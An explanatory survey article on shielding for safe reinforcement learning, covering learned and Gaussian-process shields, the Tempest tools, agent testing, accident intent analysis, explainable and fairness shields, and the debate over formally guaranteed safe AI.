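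A robust shield can also prevent its own improvement. It blocks actions known to be risky, but also actions the agent has not tried often enough, so the agent never collects the data that would show those actions are safe. To avoid this, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and pick any action at random. This gives up safety during training, which was the main reason to use a shield.

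The learned shields still helped a great deal in some of the five test worlds. In one, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and in about 4% with a learned one. A shield computed from the true model led to a similar crash rate, but the agent earned more than twice as much reward with it. In a world with a simulated aircraft, about 8% of episodes ended in a violation even though the shield's limit was 5%. That limit applies to each action rather than to the whole episode, and the shield there mostly had to fall back on the least risky action.

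How far ahead the shield looked also mattered. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier but more rewarding one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, 40.1% of episodes ended badly, the same as with no shield. When it looked ahead 100 steps, none did.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) addresses continuous systems whose dynamics are unknown. The shield models these dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with each prediction. Before the agent acts, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took its chosen action once and a simple backup controller then took over. It allows the action only if the predicted states, including their margins of error, stay safe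 and end in a region where the backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

The guarantee comes from adding up the risks of all the steps. For example, a tolerance of 0.0001 at each of 1,000 steps gives a safety probability of at least 90% for the whole run. But it holds only if the margins of error are accurate, and early in training they were not, which led to some violations. The engineer also has to supply the backup controller and its safe region, and finding these takes knowledge of dynamics that are supposed to be unknown. At the end of training, the method had a perfect safety record in all ten test tasks. In the hardest one, where a simulated robot learns to hop, the shield kept the robot upright by overriding the agent at every step.

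### Why few people use shields

Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that shielding "has not seen a lot of applications in RL research yet" and give two reasons. First, their own program, Tempest, is as far as they know the only tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments, and it runs from the command line. Most reinforcement learning researchers work in Python, so users had to write their own code to read Tempest's output and connect it to the agent. Second, users have to describe the environment in a specialized language called PRISM and decide which details they can safely leave out, and few of them have experience with either.

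Their new Python library, tempestpy, mostly removes the first obstacle. With a few lines of code, it computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then adds a pre-shield or post-shield to any environment that uses Gymnasium, a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning. The update also adds algorithms with guaranteed accuracy to Tempest itself for models that combine chance with an opponent.

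The user still has to provide the PRISM model, the safety specification, the threshold and the translation function τ. Pranger and Könighofer call building faithful models "a formidable challenge". They automate it only for MiniGridSafe, their extension of a popular collection of small grid worlds. There the program generates the model from the definition of the environment, so the two match by construction and the user does not need to write τ. This is useful for learning how shielding works, but it requires code that already contains the complete rules of the environment, which nobody has for a city street.

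They demonstrate the library in two of these worlds, averaging over five training runs. In the first, the agent has to cross slippery ground next to lava and slips down the slope with 10% probability. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the second world, an opponent patrols the grid, and the shield accounts for the worst moves the opponent could make. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent.

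Tempest still stores every state individually, which restricts it to small models. Pranger and Könighofer plan to replace this with a more compact representation and to generate models automatically for other software, including the robot simulator Isaac Lab.

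## What else does she think formal methods can do for learning systems?

An environment model takes a lot of work to build, and an engineer can use it to compute more than a shield. In the talk slides *Trusted AI at TU Graz*, Könighofer (2024) proposes modelling a system's behaviour and then using the model for testing, verification, enforcing safety, monitoring fairness, explanation and risk analysis. In the abstract of an earlier talk, *Formal Methods for Trusted AI*, Könighofer (2023) names safety, accountability and explainability as the aims. She and her co-authors have since published an example of nearly every use on the 2024 list.

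She places this work in "bilateral AI", which combines two traditions. Symbolic AI, as she explained to Baustädter in April 2026, follows clear rules, draws logical conclusions, plans ahead and gives mathematical guarantees. Sub-symbolic AI learns from data. Computing a shield is symbolic, and reinforcement learning is sub-symbolic. The two traditions complement each other because learning copes better with worlds too large for exact calculation, while symbolic methods provide the guarantees that learning lacks. Könighofer heads a research unit in BilAI, an Austrian programme on bilateral AI that runs from 2024 to 2029.

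Könighofer writes on her TU Graz page that formal methods should improve the performance of learning systems, not only restrain them. Her group's page, TU Graz's *Team Könighofer*, mentions using formal methods to design better rewards and generate artificial training data.

### Testing where a mistake matters

A shield keeps an agent safe without revealing how the agent would behave on its own. Testing can reveal that, but most of an agent's decisions are harmless, so a tester has to find the ones that could cause harm.

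In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Tappler, Cano and colleagues looked for dangerous situations in the video game Super Mario Bros. Their program searches for any sequence of moves that completes a level, backing up and trying something else whenever the character dies. The points on the successful route where it had to back up are dangerous, because a wrong move there can make death unavoidable. The researchers placed trained agents at these points and let them play for 40 steps. An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed 10% of the basic tests, while the agent with the most moves to choose from failed about 38%. Tappler and colleagues suggest that the penalty for losing a life, though large, may have been too weak to make the second agent safe.

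This kind of testing needs only a copy of the game, not a model of it. But an agent that passes may still fail in a situation nobody tried.

With a model, testing can produce a proof. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, calculate two probabilities of staying safe from each state. One assumes that the agent makes the best possible choice wherever nobody has tested it, and the other assumes the worst. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

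1. Rank the states by how much the choice of action there affects safety.
2. Check what the agent does in the highest-ranked states.
3. Fix those choices in the model and recalculate both probabilities.

The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the rounds go on. If the pessimistic probability meets the safety requirement, the agent is safe starting from that state, whatever it does in untested states.

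In a small grid world with slippery ground around lava, the algorithm classified all 196 states after checking only 33 of the agent's decisions. The agent was safe when it started from 145 of the states and unsafe from the other 51. When the researchers picked the decisions at random, they had to check almost every state. The first agent had always started its training from the same place. A second agent, trained from random starting points, was safe wherever safety was possible.

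They also tested drone controllers that other researchers had designed specifically to be safe. The model had 25,517 states. At the two highest of five wind settings, the controllers behaved unsafely in 15 and 775 states from which a safe flight was possible.

Könighofer and her co-authors can verify a learned policy without looking inside the network if the environment is small enough and the agent always chooses the same action in the same state. The proof is only as reliable as the model of the environment. For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, they grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. This reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but they could miss an unsafe decision, so the result was no longer a proof.

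### Accountability after an accident

If an autonomous car hits a pedestrian, investigators may want to know whether the car was steering towards the collision or could hardly have avoided it. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare the car's policy with the policies most and least likely to cause the collision. They calculate two quantities:

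- The scope of agency is the difference between the highest and lowest collision probabilities that any policy could achieve. It measures how much the car's choices mattered.
- The intention quotient is the position of the car's own policy between those extremes, from 0 for the safest to 1 for the most dangerous.

For example, suppose the safest driving would have led to a collision 10% of the time, the most dangerous 60%, and the car's own policy 50%. The scope is then 0.5 and the quotient is (50 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.8. The researchers average both quantities over the moments before the accident. If the scope is at least 0.5, they count a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intent and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it.

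In their simulated accident, the road was slippery and a parked truck hid the pedestrian. The first car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope was only 0.18, too low for any conclusion. The algorithm then varied the circumstances, for instance by removing the truck or making the road less slippery. Adding 20 variations raised the scope to 0.52 and the quotient to 0.86, which counts as evidence of intent. A second car, in the same accident, had a quotient of 0.14. A third remained at 0.53 even after the algorithm examined 100 scenarios, so the result was inconclusive.

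"Intent" here means only that the car behaved much as it would have if it had been aiming for the collision. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that real intention also depends on an agent's beliefs, which a policy does not show, and they claim only incomplete evidence. The result also depends on which policies the car is compared with. The researchers excluded cars that stop when no pedestrian is near, because they would make a normal driver look more dangerous. The legal relevance is still hypothetical. The researchers consider it plausible that the law should hold manufacturers to a higher standard for agents that cause harm intentionally than for those that cause it negligently or accidentally.

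### Explaining why a shield blocks an action

A shield is usually a huge table that lists the allowed actions for each state. The table is exact but doesn't show why an action is allowed. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) turn the table into decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions such as "is the obstacle less than 5 metres away?"

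They first sort states into four categories, using the same risks and threshold as the shield:

- **Safe:** every action is within the threshold.
- **Critical:** some actions are within it and others are not.
- **Dangerous:** every action exceeds it, but no violation has happened yet.
- **Unsafe:** the agent has already violated the specification.

The explanation then has three levels. In the example, a vehicle is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and an operator asks why the vehicle is not allowed to keep its speed.

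1. The first tree gives the category of the state. This one is critical, because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
2. The second tree shows which actions the shield allows. Only braking is safe, because the distance is less than 5 metres. Beyond that, the vehicle could also keep its speed.
3. The third tree shows what could happen after the forbidden action. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it moves to position 5, and from there even braking leads to a collision within two steps.

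When chance is involved, the third tree collects the most likely paths to a violation until their combined probability exceeds the threshold. On a simulated frozen lake, for example, the tree for a forbidden step north contains paths with a combined 8% probability of falling into a hole, above the 7.5% limit.

The researchers computed the first tree in advance and the others on request. The table gives the trees' sizes for a simulated motorway, along with the size of a single tree for the whole shield.

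| Motorway task | Entries in the shield's table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes at level 1 | Average nodes at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree. Splitting the tree into levels helps a lot when the car can change speed, but hardly at all when it cannot. The trees depend on somebody choosing useful features, such as the distance to the nearest car. Rieder and colleagues measure how understandable a tree is by its number of nodes, and they have not yet tested the trees on people.

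Könighofer told Baustädter that her group is connecting the shield to a large language model so that users can easily get explanations of the shield's decisions. The trees reproduce the shield's classifications exactly, but a language model could introduce mistakes when it puts them into everyday words. Such mistakes could mislead someone relying on the explanation, though they would not make the system less safe.

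### Shields for fair decisions

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) applies shielding to programs that accept or reject people, for example for a job or a loan. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the program's recommendation and a penalty for overriding it, then makes the final decision. It can enforce, for example, demographic parity, which here means that the acceptance rates of two groups differ by no more than a set limit after, say, 100 decisions. The shield guarantees fairness in every run, while most earlier methods achieve it on average over many runs.

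The algorithm works backwards from the last decision, assigning infinite cost to an unfair final result and zero cost to a fair one. At each earlier step, the shield follows or overrides the recommendation, whichever has the lower expected cost from then on. It stores only how many people from each group have applied and how many it has accepted. This keeps the computation manageable, but two identical applicants can get different answers depending on who applied before them.

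Unlike a drone's shield, this one keeps its guarantee even if its forecast is inaccurate. Wrong estimates of future applicants may make it override more recommendations than necessary, but the outcome is still fair because the rule concerns decisions the shield makes itself, as with the traffic lights in the earliest work.

Cano and colleagues tested the shields on four standard datasets, including data on credit and criminal justice. Without a shield, the programs broke demographic parity in 44% of cases. They broke equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among people who merited acceptance, in 65%. With a shield they broke neither. With a limit of 10 percentage points, the average loss of accuracy under demographic parity was at most about 9%. Under equal opportunity it was at most about 20% in five of the seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, but between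 52% and 60% in the other two, which is enough to make a program of little use.

Staying fair over several periods is harder, because periods that are each fair can add up to an unfair total. Suppose a company rejects everyone in one quarter, when 1 applicant comes from group A and 99 from group B. In the next quarter, it accepts everyone, with 99 applicants from A and 1 from B. The two groups have equal acceptance rates in each quarter, but over both quarters the company has accepted 99% of group A and 1% of group B. Shields that were recomputed each period to account for past decisions maintained fairness in all the test runs. For equal opportunity, however, the conditions for a guarantee held in only about half of the runs.

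### Planning for better performance

The clearest example of formal methods improving performance comes from nanotechnology. A scanning tunnelling microscope can push single molecules across a surface with its tip, but human experts need months to arrange about 100 atoms. *Efficient and Safe Molecular Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Constraint Solving* (Pranger, Ramsauer and colleagues, ICML 2026) automates the job in simulation.

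Their program first assigns each molecule a target position, keeping the total distance as short as possible, and a corridor to travel along. A molecule sitting in another's corridor has to leave first, and a molecule whose target lies in another's corridor has to wait. A constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, looks for an order that meets these requirements. If none exists, for example because two molecules block each other, the program rules out the conflicting assignments and tries again. Once it finds an order, agents trained by reinforcement learning push the molecules along their corridors one at a time.

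The solver thus handles the part of the problem that involves all the molecules at once, and each agent only has to learn to steer one molecule along an empty path. The system built structures of up to 420 molecules. Over 165 runs it moved more than 30,000 molecules with 10 collisions, or about one in 3,000. The plan is free of collisions, but the learned agents kept to the corridor between 97.3% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the type of molecule. The researchers still have to transfer the method to a real microscope, whose tip can change during use.

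### Certification and "guaranteed safe AI"

The explanation and testing methods could also help with certification, which Könighofer hopes shields will make possible in urban driving and medical devices. An inspector could use the trees to see why a shield blocks an action, and the tests to see how much the agent depends on the shield.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar combination of model, specification and proof for AI in general. It calls for a world model that describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within that model. In shielding, the algorithm that computes the shield acts as the verifier, and the proof covers the actions the shield allows instead of the AI itself. The larger difference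 is that each of Könighofer's shields covers one task and a few hazards, while the proposal is meant to extend to very capable systems that act in many areas of life.

Andrew Dickson (2024) criticizes such plans in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology do not provide such rules for the real world. He adds that even with the rules, a prover would need more accurate data about the state of the world than anyone can collect.

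This objection is weaker for a shield that keeps a drone away from walls, because the model needs little more than a map and some limits on the wind. It is more serious for the applications Könighofer hopes to reach. A shield for urban driving has to allow for whatever pedestrians might do, and one for a medical device may need a model of how a patient's body responds to treatment.
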